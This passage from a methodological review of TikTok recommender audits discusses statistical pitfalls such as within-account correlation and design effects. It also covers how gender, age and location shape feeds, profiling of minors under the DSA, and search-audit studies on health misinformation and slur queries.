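Auditors can detect some of these faults early by checking where a proxy really is before creating an account, and by running a few trial accounts and requesting their data before the main study begins. Mosnar and colleagues checked their data after the experiments. If they had checked a trial account first, they might have discovered the missing likes and follows in time to use the app instead.

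### Why the account is the unit of analysis

Audits can also disagree because researchers overestimate how much data they have. The 200 videos an account receives are not 200 independent observations, because each video affects what comes next. If an account happens to receive several cooking videos early on and watches them, it will probably receive more. Another account following the same rules may receive none at first and go on to receive different videos. A few chance events therefore partly determine which 200 videos an account receives.

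Suppose a team runs ten accounts in each of two groups, and each account receives 200 videos. In one group, 8% of the videos are on the topic under study, and in the other, 12%. If all the videos were independent, the team could compare the percentages with a standard test:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, p is the overall share of 10%, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of videos in each group, both 2,000. This gives a z of about 4.2. A z above 1.96 usually counts as statistically significant. If there were no real effect, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, and one as large as 4.2 about once in 40,000 times.

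The calculation changes if videos from the same account tend to resemble each other. Statisticians describe this with a within-account correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the videos in an account's feed are no more alike than videos from different accounts in the group, and 1 if every account receives either only videos on the topic or none at all. The design effect shows how much the correlation inflates the variance of a group's average:

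design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 200 videos per account and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. The 2,000 videos in each group therefore carry about as much information as 96 independent ones. The team corrects z by dividing it by the square root of 20.9, which lowers it from about 4.2 to 0.9. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than a third of the time.

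Collecting more videos from the same accounts hardly helps. With 2,000 videos per account instead of 200, each group would contain the equivalent of 100 independent videos, up from 96. Ten times as many accounts, with 200 videos each, would provide the equivalent of about 960.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and it implies large differences between accounts, with shares typically nine or ten percentage points from the average. If the correlation were 0.01, z would be 2.4 and the difference would still be significant. Researchers can estimate the correlation only by running several accounts in each group. With one account per group, they cannot separate the effect of the treatment from differences between the individual accounts.

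Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, show that the choice of unit can determine whether a difference is statistically significant. They recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos by political creators every hour to test whether TikTok gave one side less reach. When they treated every hourly count as independent, the probability of a difference as large as the one they found arising by chance seemed to be below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The difference was no longer significant when they used one value per creator's account.

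To see which analysis to trust, they randomly reassigned the political sides among the accounts 3,000 times. This removed any real effect of politics, so a sound test should have found a significant difference about 5% of the time. The account-level test found one 4% of the time, and the test on hourly counts 95% of the time. Their design effect of about 180 shouldn't be applied to test accounts, because it mostly reflects how little a video's view count changes from hour to hour. But the same error can occur whenever researchers count repeated observations of one account as separate evidence.

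TikTok audits with test accounts often make the error of treating videos from the same account as independent. Kaplan and colleagues did this when they combined the 400 videos from each pair of accounts. In their first cooking test, 16% of videos were about cooking after skipping, compared with 4.75% after using "Not Interested". Treating the videos as independent gives a z of about 5.2 for this difference, but a within-account correlation of 0.1 would reduce it to only 1.1.

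The 15 repeated runs are better evidence for the button, because all ten of the significant differences favoured it over skipping. If the two methods worked equally well, the probability of all ten differences pointing the same way would be only 1 in 512, assuming the runs were independent. Kaplan and colleagues' conclusion that the button generally works better therefore looks sound, even if some of the individual results are less certain than the tests indicate.

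Pecher and colleagues also report some extremely small probabilities. For one group of four accounts that watched both sides of US politics, they put the probability that chance explained the difference between the sides at about 2 × 10⁻²². But if chance alone decided which side each account saw more of, all four would lean the same way one time in eight. A figure as small as theirs is possible only if the test treated repeated observations from the same accounts as independent. The difference may be real, but four accounts are too few to establish it with nearly that much certainty.

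Audits that use few accounts are also likely to contradict each other. Suppose the difference between 8% and 12% in the invented example is real and the correlation is 0.1. An audit with ten accounts per group would have only about a 15% chance of finding a significant difference, and one with 45 per group would have about a 50% chance. Two teams that ran the larger audit identically on an unchanged platform would therefore disagree about half the time on whether the difference was significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, each team would need around 90 accounts per group, more than Pecher and colleagues used in their whole study.

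### Making a repetition informative

A repeated audit is most informative when its control accounts run at the same time as the accounts under study. If a big football match fills TikTok with sports videos, both groups should receive more of them. Researchers can then compare the gap between the groups across the two audits, which is safer than comparing the raw figures. Parallel controls do not help with problems that affect only some accounts, such as bans, faulty proxies or missing likes.

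Using several accounts per condition helps with those problems and makes it possible to measure the noise floor properly. Mosnar and colleagues ran most scenarios with a single pair. They repeated a few with new accounts and found no significant differences, which is reassuring, but two pairs give little evidence of how much accounts normally vary. Pecher and colleagues ran four accounts for each combination of topic and opinion. Ibrahim and Girmay recommend care when there are so few accounts, even with statistical methods that allow for clustering, since some of these methods are unreliable for a few dozen accounts or fewer. One alternative is to shuffle the group labels among the accounts many times and count how often the shuffled data produces a difference as large as the real one.

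Researchers should also choose their measure in advance. Ibrahim and Girmay tried 24 defensible ways of analysing their data, varying the unit, the outcome and the languages included. Nineteen gave a significant result, but not all in the same direction, so choosing an analysis afterwards would have let them support opposite conclusions. They had registered their main analysis before running any tests, and they recommend publishing the results of all reasonable alternatives alongside it.

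If researchers release the videos their accounts received, others can apply a new measure to old data. With the complete feeds from 2021, Mosnar and colleagues could have calculated average hashtag similarity for both years and checked whether it had really fallen. They published their code and data, so a future team can make that comparison with 2025. Pecher and colleagues published their analysis code and offer their data to researchers on request.

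Researchers need to repeat the same audit regularly to find out when a change happened and whether it lasted, because even good data from two dates cannot show either. If TikTok reduces the weight its recommender gives to viewing time, as the European Commission wants, a team that was already running the audit every month could check whether the gap between accounts that linger on a topic and their controls narrowed afterwards. If TikTok made the change only in the EU, accounts in a non-EU country with the same recommender could help rule out other causes.

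## What changes with gender, age and location

Even identical accounts receive different videos, so two accounts that differ in gender, age or location almost certainly will too. If their feeds differ by more than those of identical accounts, auditors still have to work out why. TikTok can respond to an attribute the user never stated, and feeds can differ between groups even if the recommender ignores the attribute.

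### Four routes from an attribute to a feed

| Route | Example | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Declared value | A user enters a date of birth that makes them 16, and TikTok withholds mature videos | Change only the date of birth |
| Inferred value | TikTok estimates from a user's activity that they are about 16, whatever date they entered | Very little from outside, because the estimate depends on behaviour |
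| Correlated behaviour | Teenagers watch more gaming videos, so they receive more of them | Give accounts of the same declared age different viewing habits |
| Supply and legal restrictions | Creators in a country post mostly in its language, or a law bans some advertisements to minors | Compare the videos and rules that apply to each place or age group |

If TikTok used declared gender to choose videos, it could reduce the difference between women's and men's feeds by ignoring it. But if the feeds differ because women and men watch different things, hiding their gender from the recommender would change little.

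TikTok's outline of its recommender does not list age or gender as factors, but its privacy policy lets it estimate both. According to *Inferred Profiling of Age, Gender, and Interests*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks platforms' terms, TikTok infers users' age range, gender and interests from their behaviour and content, even if they never provided this information. ConductAtlas adds that TikTok may use these profiles to choose content as well as advertisements.

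The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reported that TikTok used analytics tools to estimate users' ages for business purposes, but not to keep children under 13 off the platform. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, commenting on the same investigation, said that TikTok analysed faces and voices to infer age and gender, including for recommendations. It is still unclear how much weight the recommender gives to these estimates.

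Test accounts may miss some of this. Under the US privacy policy of July 2026, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *TikTok Privacy Policy*, TikTok may collect faceprints and voiceprints "from your user content", but an account that only watches videos has no such content. Real users can also state their gender after signing up. A version of TikTok's *Privacy Policy* on the company's careers site mentions gender among the details that people may share through surveys, promotions and contests, which test accounts normally skip.

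Auditors find it especially hard to distinguish the effect of an inferred attribute, such as gender, from that of correlated behaviour. If an account watches only make-up tutorials and TikTok starts to show it videos about pregnancy, TikTok may have inferred that the user is a woman. Or it may recommend those videos because people who watch make-up tutorials also tend to watch videos about pregnancy, which requires no estimate of gender. The feed looks the same in both cases, so auditors would need TikTok's internal records to determine which explanation is correct.

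### Testing the usual argument about gender

A common argument about gender goes like this:

1. Two accounts differ only in declared gender.
2. Their feeds differ.
3. Therefore, the platform treats women and men differently.

Test accounts can only hint at a gender through a name. Sabri and colleagues, for example, used the names Jacob and Emily. If Emily's feed differs from Jacob's, TikTok may have responded to something about the names other than gender. Using many names for each gender would make this less likely.

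The phones can differ too. If Emily runs on one phone and Jacob on another, an old advertising ID or a block on one phone could explain the result. If they take turns on the same phone, they run at different times, and traces of one account may affect the other. Researchers can reduce both problems by running several pairs and swapping the phones between genders, so that a faulty phone affects women's and men's accounts equally.

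The gap must also exceed the noise floor. Researchers can shuffle the gender labels to test whether feeds are more alike within each gender than between genders, but only if they have enough accounts. With three accounts per gender, there are only ten ways to divide the six accounts into two groups of three, so even the most extreme result has a 10% probability of arising by chance, above the usual 5% threshold. With four accounts per gender, there are 35 ways, and that probability falls to about 3%.

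The conclusion also depends on all the accounts following the same rule for what to watch. Breaches of that rule are hard to spot when a language model chooses the videos, because it may choose differently when playing a woman than when playing a man.

Differences in advertisements may come from the advertisers. Sabri and colleagues note that TikTok lets them target users by the price of their phone. If a cosmetics company asks TikTok to reach only women, Emily and Jacob may see different advertisements even if the recommender chooses their other videos in the same way.

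The few audits that have tested gender on TikTok suggest that it matters less than other factors. Sabri and colleagues ran 24 accounts with different names, ages and phones in March and April 2026, and another 32 to test interactions. They concluded that what an account did mattered more than its demographics. Liking and sharing, for example, raised advertisements to as much as 37.6% of videos, compared with 29.4% across all 32 accounts. According to Mosnar and colleagues, Kaplan and Sapiezynski (2024) tested demographics in the TikTok app and found that age had the most effect on both videos and advertisements. Gender could still have a larger effect when TikTok has better evidence of it than a name.

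### What women and men report seeing

Real users' feeds can differ much more than those of test accounts. In *What's Political on TikTok?*, Greenfield, Wang and colleagues asked 366 adults in the United States to use a browser extension to label at least 40 videos each in their own For You feeds, marking those they considered political and explaining their choices. The data dates from July to September 2023, although the paper appeared in 2026.

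The researchers tested 16 possible links between a user's attributes and a political topic. Only two were statistically significant. Women and more liberal participants were more likely to mention gender and sexuality rights when explaining why a video was political. The estimated gap between women and men was 6.6 percentage points after adjusting for age, ideology, education and ethnicity. Women did not report significantly more political videos overall.

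This study cannot isolate the effect of declared gender. The researchers took participants' sex from Prolific, the recruitment website, and did not know what gender TikTok had on record, if any. Participants had also been active on TikTok for at least a month, so their behaviour had already influenced their feeds. If women had watched more videos about abortion or transgender rights, TikTok could have shown them more of these videos without using their gender.

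The participants decided what each video was about, so some of the gap may reflect differences in their judgments rather than in their feeds. Among videos that at least two participants had called political, agreement between their explanations was low for 68%. Two people might watch the same clip about a school sports team, and one might say it is about transgender rights and the other that it is about education policy. If women chose the first description more often than men, the study would find a gap even if their feeds were identical.

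Greenfield and colleagues found that the association with gender did not differ significantly between videos that appeared in several participants' feeds and those that appeared in only one. This does not rule out differences in perception, which could affect both kinds. Researchers could measure perception directly by comparing how women and men describe the same video, and measure exposure by having people who do not know the viewer's gender label every video.

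The results from test accounts and real users are easier to reconcile if the gap between women's and men's feeds has two parts. Let Y(g, b) be the share of a feed about some topic when the platform receives gender signal g and the user behaves in way b. With w for women and m for men:

Y(w, b_w) − Y(m, b_m) = [Y(w, b_m) − Y(m, b_m)] + [Y(w, b_w) − Y(w, b_m)]

The difference between men's and women's feeds has two parts. One is the effect of the gender signal when behaviour stays the same, which test accounts can measure. The other is the effect of behaviour when the signal stays the same. Suppose a topic makes up 2% of the feed for accounts named Jacob that behave like typical men, 2.5% for accounts named Emily that behave the same way, and 8% for accounts named Emily that behave like typical women. The total gap is six percentage points, but only half a point comes from the name. A study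 of real users could correctly report a gap of six points, and an audit with test accounts could correctly report half a point.

### Location and the choice of measure

Location has a clearer effect than gender, which is unsurprising because TikTok says it uses a user's region and includes local creators in the feed. Boeker and Urman tested the effect of location in 2021 with accounts in the United States and Canada. The feeds of accounts in the same country had more posts in common than those of accounts in different countries. All the accounts were set to English, so the language setting cannot explain the difference.

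Boeker and Urman then compared US accounts in English with German accounts in German, and moved some accounts back and forth between the two countries by changing their proxies. Location still had a strong effect. In a third test, eight US accounts used English, German, Spanish or French. These accounts received mostly English videos whatever their language setting, and accounts with the same setting did not always have the most similar feeds. Boeker and Urman concluded that location matters more than language.

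Mosnar and colleagues repeated the location test in early 2025 with accounts in Germany, France, Romania and Ukraine. Each had a control account in the United States that behaved identically. The size of the location effect depended heavily on how the researchers compared hashtags.

| Accounts compared | Jaccard similarity (strict) | Any full or partial match (lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| US control accounts with each other | 25% to 38% | About 80% to 90% |
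| Accounts abroad with each other or with US accounts | Roughly a tenth as high | About 65% |
| Exception | Germany, closer to the US accounts | Ukraine, less similar |

Being in another country reduced similarity by about 90% on the strict measure, but only by roughly a fifth to a quarter on the lenient one.

One likely reason is that hashtags reflect language as well as subject. Suppose a French recipe video has the hashtags "cuisine", "recette" and "foodtiktok", and an American one has "cooking", "recipe" and "food". Their strict similarity is 0% because they share no hashtag, but their lenient similarity is 100% because "food" is part of "foodtiktok". A low strict score can therefore result from a difference in language rather than subject, and a perfect lenient score can result from a single generic word. Mosnar and colleagues suggest that the Ukrainian account scored lower on the lenient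 measure because of hashtags in non-Latin script. Researchers would need to label the videos' subjects in every language to find out whether people in different countries see videos on different subjects.

Even the strict result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a tenth of 25% to 38% is roughly 3%, and Mosnar and colleagues elsewhere report similarities as low as 2% between control accounts with the same set-up. The study also had only one account in each foreign country, and TikTok flagged the German one as suspicious before it had completed its four sessions. Still, the results from the French, Romanian and Ukrainian accounts all pointed in the same direction, and Boeker and Urman had found the same with a different measure.

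Both teams used TikTok's website and changed only the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and indicates roughly where it is. The app can use other location signals too. Lin, a former technology and human rights fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, notes that TikTok's US policy of 2024 mentioned the SIM card as well as the IP address. Since January 2026, TikTok may also collect a US user's precise location if they have turned on location services. An American phone behind a German proxy could therefore send TikTok conflicting signals, and researchers who audit the app need to check all of them.

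### Comparing countries after the US joint venture

Comparisons with the United States have become harder to interpret since the joint venture took over there and committed to retraining the recommender. Duong and Naidu (2026), in *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*, found that terms that once applied worldwide now have a separate US version, while terms elsewhere changed much less. Neither the commitment nor the new terms show when a retrained recommender came into use, or whether its recommendations differ from the old ones.

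If US and French feeds now differ more than they did in 2025, the cause could be a new US recommender, a change in the videos available, or a change in French users' interests. A new audit could narrow this down by repeating Mosnar and colleagues' method and comparing the results with their published data. If US feeds have moved away from French and Romanian ones, while French and Romanian feeds remain as similar to each other as before, that would point to a change in the United States. The cause could still be moderation rather than the recommender, because the venture also sets its own moderation policies, which could remove different videos.

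### Teenagers, adults and the under-13 mode

Age is easier to test than gender because TikTok asks for a date of birth. According to Sabri and colleagues, Kaplan and Sapiezynski found that advertisements shown to two 18-year-old accounts were more alike than those shown to 13-year-old accounts. Their audit is evidence that declared age affected advertising at the time, but it predates the US joint venture and so doesn't show how large the effect is now.

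Sabri and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Xue and colleagues, which found that protections for young users were minimally effective and that youth and adult accounts differed little in their exposure to harmful content. TikTok says it withholds overtly mature videos from users aged 13 to 17. Both may be true, because a video that promotes extreme dieting, for example, can be harmful without being overtly mature.

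When harmful videos are rare, a finding of little difference is also unreliable unless the sample is large. Suppose they make up 4% of an adult's feed and 2% of a teenager's. In 200 videos each, the adult would see about eight and the teenager about four. Chance could easily produce that gap, so a small audit would probably miss a filter that halved the number of harmful videos.

In the United States, TikTok automatically puts new users in a separate mode for children if the date of birth they enter makes them younger than 13, according to *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2025). In this mode, children can like or report videos but cannot search, comment, post or send messages. TikTok says it works with an outside company to select the videos.

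The researchers recorded 1,471 recommendations in this mode, covering 485 different videos. They judged 83% of these videos not to be directed at children, using the definition in the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. A video made for adults can still be suitable for a child, so this figure does not measure harmful content. The researchers found nine inappropriate videos, some sexually explicit or profane. They worry that children will find the mode dull and lie about their age to get into the regular app.

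An audit that compares a 12-year-old's account with a 14-year-old's in the United States therefore compares two different selections of videos, and reveals little about how the recommender treats age. The age boundary can also depend on location. In July 2026, according to ConductAtlas, TikTok extended its limited-data service for under-13s to 13-year-olds in Florida. Researchers who use accounts registered to 13-year-olds should check which rules apply in each state.

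Behaviour can also reveal age. Figueira and colleagues cite earlier work in which accounts in the regular app received more child-directed videos when they behaved like children. This suggests that a child who enters a false date of birth may still get a child's feed, but without the restrictions of the under-13 mode. The Canadian regulators found that TikTok removes about 500,000 underage users a year in Canada alone, after it has collected their data and used it to recommend videos.

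### Advertising to minors under the DSA

Legal restrictions can also make teenagers' feeds differ from adults'. Article 28(2) of the DSA prohibits platforms from showing profiling-based advertisements to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Profiling here means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their interests.

The prohibition applies only to advertisements as defined in Article 3(r) of the DSA, which requires that a platform present the message "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information". A video that a cosmetics brand pays TikTok to promote is therefore an advertisement. If the brand instead pays a popular creator to post the same video, TikTok receives no money for promoting it and the definition does not apply. The recommender may then show the video to a 16-year-old because she is interested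 in make-up.

Platforms must let creators declare that a video is promotional. On TikTok, creators can turn on a setting that adds the label "Paid partnership" or "Promotional content". An unlabelled promotional video may break EU consumer law, which bans hidden marketing regardless of who is paid. But *The DSA's Blind Spot* argues that no EU law specifically requires platforms to prevent promotional videos from reaching minors through profiling.

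For that paper, researchers tested what this means in practice by running pairs of accounts through proxies in Germany in December 2025. Each pair had one account for a 16- or 17-year-old and one for a 20- or 21-year-old of the same gender. Both accounts in a pair followed the same topic, which was beauty, fitness, gaming or politics. On the first day, the accounts searched for their topic, then watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos. Over the next ten days, they used the feed for an hour a day and kept responding to their topic in the same way. The researchers dropped the politics pair because its videos were hard to classify, leaving three pairs and 7,095 videos.

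A model that analyses images and text sorted the videos into formal advertisements (labelled by TikTok), disclosed advertisements (labelled by their creators), undisclosed advertisements and ordinary videos. It found 1,346 advertisements in total. Disclosed advertisements were rare, so the table combines them with undisclosed ones as "creator advertisements".

| Account | Formal advertisements | Of these, on the account's topic | Creator advertisements | Of these, on the account's topic |
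|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 21 | 1 (5%) | 148 | 136 (92%) |
| Beauty, adult | 6 | 2 (33%) | 240 | 154 (64%) |
| Fitness, minor | 0 | – | 45 | 40 (89%) |
| Fitness, adult | 301 | 58 (19%) | 233 | 214 (92%) |
| Gaming, minor | 7 | 3 (43%) | 44 | 41 (93%) |
| Gaming, adult | 208 | 49 (24%) | 93 | 82 (88%) |

To measure profiling, the researchers compared each account with others of the same age. For example, 92% of the creator advertisements shown to the beauty-loving minor were about beauty, compared with 6% for the other two minors. This difference of 86 percentage points is the "profiling effect", which ranged from 84 to 93 points for creator advertisements shown to minors. For formal advertisements, they found no consistent profiling of minors and concluded that TikTok complies with Article 28(2).

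That conclusion about formal advertisements rests on 28 of them. The gaming minor even received a higher proportion of advertisements about gaming than the other minors did, a difference that is statistically significant under the paper's test. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives a probability of about 8% that chance would produce a difference this large. There are therefore too few advertisements to show whether TikTok profiles minors for formal advertisements.

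The number of formal advertisements is more informative, but minors did not always receive fewer than adults. The minors interested in fitness and gaming received far fewer than the adults with the same interests, while the minor interested in beauty received more. The adult interested in beauty received only six in 1,088 videos, compared with 301 in 2,341 for the adult interested in fitness. With one account per combination of age and interest, it is impossible to tell whether the adult beauty account was unusual or whether the effect of age depends on the topic.

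The researchers emphasise that the profiling of minors through creator advertisements was five to eight times as strong as the profiling of adults through formal advertisements. This comparison varies both age group and advertisement type. For creator advertisements alone, the effect was 84 to 93 points for minors and 60 to 87 for adults, so most of the contrast comes from the type of advertisement rather than the user's age.

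Creator advertisements can be expected to match an account's interests because they reach users through the ordinary recommender, which would tend to show beauty videos to an account that watched, liked and bookmarked them. The results support the conclusion that personalised commercial videos reach minors through a part of the feed that Article 28(2) does not cover. This matters for the law even though the results do not show that TikTok deliberately targets minors with hidden advertising.

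Classification errors could have inflated the results for undisclosed advertisements. The model's labels for the type of advertisement matched those of human raters about 90% of the time, but the raters checked roughly equal numbers of each type, whereas most videos in the feeds were ordinary. If the model mislabelled 5% of some 6,000 ordinary videos as undisclosed advertisements, these errors would make up about 300 of the roughly 750 videos it labelled that way. Many would also match the account's interest because much of the feed did. Checking a random sample of the whole feed would give a better estimate of the error rate.

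Three pairs are too few to estimate how much the results vary between teenagers, and each account had only one interest, unlike most real teenagers. The minors' accounts also listed their true ages. If a 15-year-old claims to be 20, Article 28(2) protects them only if TikTok knows with reasonable certainty that they are a minor, and it is unclear whether an age estimated from behaviour would be enough. In Canada, TikTok has agreed to stop using inferred interests to target advertisements at under-18s, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, but this also depends on knowing who is under 18. Researchers could give several accounts an adult's date of birth and a teenager's viewing habits, then check whether they receive fewer formal advertisements than accounts that behave like adults.

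## Auditing search results with controlled queries

In a search audit, researchers choose the query and can vary its wording, the account, the place and the time. Search results should be more stable than feeds because they come from the limited set of videos that match the query. Two accounts that search for "breast biopsy what to expect" will probably receive many of the same videos. Researchers still need identical accounts to measure the noise floor.

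However, people don't always think of their own queries, because TikTok suggests search terms in the search bar and alongside videos. *TikTok Search Recommendations* (2025) notes that the company barely explains how it generates these suggestions. An audit that starts with a typed query can't show how often TikTok suggested that query to users.

### Comparing two ranked lists

Two lists of results can contain different videos, or the same videos in a different order. Jaccard similarity measures only the overlap. Researchers can account for order with an edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions, replacements or swaps of neighbouring videos needed to turn one list into the other. Dividing this by the length of the list gives a number from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

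Suppose four accounts send the same query and each receives five videos:

| Account | Results in order | Jaccard similarity to account 1 | Edit distance from account 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | – | – |
| 2 | B, A, C, D, E | 100% | 1 change, or 0.2 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, F | 67% | 1 change, or 0.2 |
| 4 | E, D, C, B, A | 100% | 4 changes, or 0.8 |

Accounts 2 and 3 have the same edit distance from account 1, but account 2 received the same videos as account 1 in a different order, while account 3 received a video that account 1 did not. Researchers therefore need both measures, because edit distance isolates differences in order only when the lists contain the same videos.

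Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the list, where users are most likely to look. If researchers are interested in a particular kind of video, such as misinformation, they can weight each result by its position:

weighted share = Σ(mᵢ / i) / Σ(1 / i)

Here i is the position, and mᵢ is 1 if the video there contains misinformation and 0 otherwise. If one video out of five contains misinformation, the ordinary share is 20% wherever that video appears. The weighted share is 44% if it comes first and 9% if it comes last.

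### Comment sections as ranked lists

Opening the comments on a particular video is like sending a fixed query, because every account receives a ranked list drawn from the same pool. Yan and Wu used this to test whether TikTok personalises comments by political leaning. They compared the comments shown to nine left-leaning accounts, eight right-leaning accounts and five new ones on 65 videos about the 2024 US election that had attracted comments from both sides.

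The accounts saw almost the same top ten comments. For every video, the average Jaccard similarity between accounts was above 92%. To find out whether political leaning affected the order, the researchers took all the pairs of accounts for each video and ranked them by edit distance, from most to least similar. They then calculated:

R = (r_B − r_W) / (N(N − 1) / 4)

Here r_B is the average rank of pairs from different groups, r_W is the average rank of pairs from the same group, and N is the number of accounts. Two groups of two accounts make six pairs. If the two same-group pairs are the most similar, their average rank is 1.5 and the other four pairs' average rank is 4.5, so R is (4.5 − 1.5) / 3 = 1. If the groups make no difference, R is around 0.

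The median R was close to 0, so on most videos political leaning had little effect on the order of comments. But R was above 0.25 on more than a quarter of the videos. The differences were especially strong on 14 videos, each with less than a 1% probability of arising by chance. Among 65 videos, chance alone should produce only one or two such results, so TikTok seems to personalise the order of comments on some videos.

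It is less clear whether accounts see more comments they would agree with. Only five of the 14 videos had a balanced enough mix of comments to test this, and all five came from one channel, C-SPAN. Right-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning comments at some of the top positions, but the results for left-leaning comments were inconsistent. Yan and Wu ran 100 tests, covering ten positions on five videos for two kinds of comment, so about five could be significant by chance. They describe this part of their study as exploratory.

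### How wording changes health results

In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested how the wording of searches about breast cancer affects TikTok's results. They divided 30 new accounts equally among six conditions, each pairing one of three kinds of wording with one of two situations (noticing a symptom or undergoing treatment). A language model wrote 14 queries for each condition, using the titles of Reddit posts as examples of how patients talk. The five accounts in each condition sent the same queries over seven days in May 2026.

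The researchers collected up to 25 results per search, 9,020 in total, of which 7,199 were about cancer. The table shows how many of those 7,199 a second language model labelled as possible misinformation.

| Wording | Example query | Noticing a symptom | Undergoing treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | "core needle biopsy breast" | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Alternative medicine | "breast swelling herbal remedies" | 54.1% | 53.5% |
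| Other patients' stories | "women sharing chemo stories" | 3.8% | 3.2% |

Alternative-medicine queries returned misinformation about eight times as often as clinical ones. Informal language can't explain the difference, because queries about other patients' stories were also informal and had the lowest rates. For alternative-medicine queries about symptoms, weighting results by position raises the share of misinformation from 54.1% to 59.2%, so it was slightly more common near the top, but it made up 48.9% of results at positions 11 to 25.

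Part of the gap is expected, because someone who searches for herbal remedies will get videos about them, and more of those videos are likely to make false claims. The study therefore doesn't show that TikTok's ranking favours misinformation. To test that, researchers could compare the results with all the videos that match the query. Jamie and colleagues suggest using paraphrases to separate the effect of wording from that of topic and intent. For example, researchers could compare the results for "can herbs shrink a breast lump" and "herbs that shrink a breast lump".

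The share of misinformation also varied widely between queries, ranging from 0% to 87.9% of all results among the alternative-medicine queries about symptoms. Some of these queries, such as "avoid biopsy breast lump", expressed distrust of doctors without asking for a remedy. The average for real users would depend on how often they type each query, which the study didn't measure.

The low rates are less certain than the high ones. The model judged each video from a single screenshot, and in a check against human labels it wrongly flagged three of 31 videos without misinformation, or about 10%. The rates below 4% for patients' stories suggest that it usually made fewer such errors. Even so, false flags could account for much of the 6% to 7% for clinical queries, though not for the 54% rate.

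The study provides little evidence about personalisation because all the accounts had the same simulated profile, that of a 45-year-old woman. As one would expect, accounts that sent the same queries received similar amounts of misinformation. In a statistical model of the results, the odds of receiving misinformation were about 9% higher for an account one standard deviation above the average, and about three times as high for a query one standard deviation above the average.

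Personalisation could have contributed to the effect of wording. Each account used only one kind of wording and opened the videos it found, so by the end of the week the alternative-medicine accounts had a history of watching alternative-medicine videos. Comparing the first day with the last wouldn't isolate the effect of that history, because the queries changed every day. Researchers could instead give accounts different histories and then have all of them search for "breast lump".

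### Searching for slurs without a comparison

A search audit also needs a comparison to show that a query caused a particular result. Matlach, Castillo and colleagues (2025) wrote *Recommending Hate* for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism. They searched TikTok for 12 racist and misogynistic slurs, three each in English, French, German and Hungarian, aimed at Black, Romani, and Arab or Muslim women. They analysed the first 25 results for each slur, 300 in total, in July and August 2024.

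The researchers concluded that 197 of the results, almost two thirds, perpetuated harmful stereotypes. They counted a video if the people in it presumably belonged to the ethnic group that the slur targets, whether or not the video itself was hateful. Only ten results contained the full slur, and five of those were explicitly hateful. The researchers argue that TikTok causes harm by associating ordinary users with a slur, and that it may direct people who search for the slur towards potential targets of abuse.

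Without a neutral query for comparison, it is hard to know how much of this association came from the slurs. One Hungarian query combined a word that some Romani people use for themselves with a sexist insult. It mostly returned videos by Romani women who used the first word about themselves. The researchers inferred that TikTok had associated the insult with Romani women. They could have tested this by searching for the first word alone. If women had appeared just as often, the insult would have made no difference.

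The small number of results containing the full slur is also weak evidence of a harmful association, because TikTok's search matches loosely even for ordinary words. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) searched for terms such as "blood" and "casino" in three languages, and only 20% to 25% of the results had any of their search terms in the caption or audio transcript.

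Some findings on slurs don't need a comparison. TikTok returned results for all 12 slurs instead of blocking the searches. It also seemed to correct the spelling of some queries without telling the user. For example, a German slur for Black women returned videos about Nigeria.

### Varying age, location and gender

Saffari and Pierri tested the effect of declared age with 36 accounts in France, Italy and Sweden. In each country, they ran three accounts for each of four ages: 13, 16, 19 and 40. In April 2026, the accounts scrolled through their feeds, searched for 21 terms related to harms such as gambling and nudity, and scrolled again. A language model then labelled a sample of the videos and classified 35% to 56% of the search results as harmful, depending on age and country.

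| Country | Harmful videos in feed before searching, age 13 | Same, age 40 | Harmful search results, age 13 | Same, age 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 9.5% | 21.8% | 41.5% | 55.6% |
| Italy | 44.2% | 7.5% | 43.1% | 49.2% |
| Sweden | 12.5% | 11.1% | 36.7% | 43.7% |

The figures don't clearly support the researchers' conclusion that the age differences in French and Swedish feeds disappeared in search. In France, the 40-year-olds' rate of harmful content was 2.3 times the 13-year-olds' in the feed and 1.3 times in search, but the gap grew slightly, from 12 to 14 percentage points. The 13-year-olds also received fewer harmful search results than the 40-year-olds in all three countries. In France and Italy, every 13-year-old account had a lower rate in search than every 40-year-old account.

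Declared age may therefore have a modest effect on search, but the pattern isn't consistent, since in Sweden the 19-year-olds had the lowest rate. The model still labelled 24% to 35% of the 13-year-olds' search results as belonging to categories that TikTok restricts to adults. These figures are rough estimates, because in a test on French videos the model flagged only a third of those that human raters considered harmful, and half of those it flagged were false alarms.

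Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, found that an account's registered age made almost no difference to its share of harmful search results. They searched for similar terms in Italy with one adult account and one registered to a 13-year-old. A language model labelled 28.44% of the adult account's results and 27.91% of the 13-year-old account's results as harmful.

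The model saw only the videos' descriptions, and its errors may have hidden a difference. Human raters checked 50 videos from adult accounts and 50 from youth accounts, half of them from searches. They judged 26 of the adults' videos harmful, compared with 15 of the youths'. If a classifier is equally accurate for both groups, its errors shrink the gap between them:

measured gap = (share of harmful videos detected − share of harmless videos wrongly flagged) × true gap

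The human raters found a gap of 22 percentage points. A model that detected 60% of harmful videos and wrongly flagged 20% of harmless ones would reduce that gap to about nine points. The human sample was small and included feed videos, so it doesn't establish that age affects search results, but it makes the null result less convincing.

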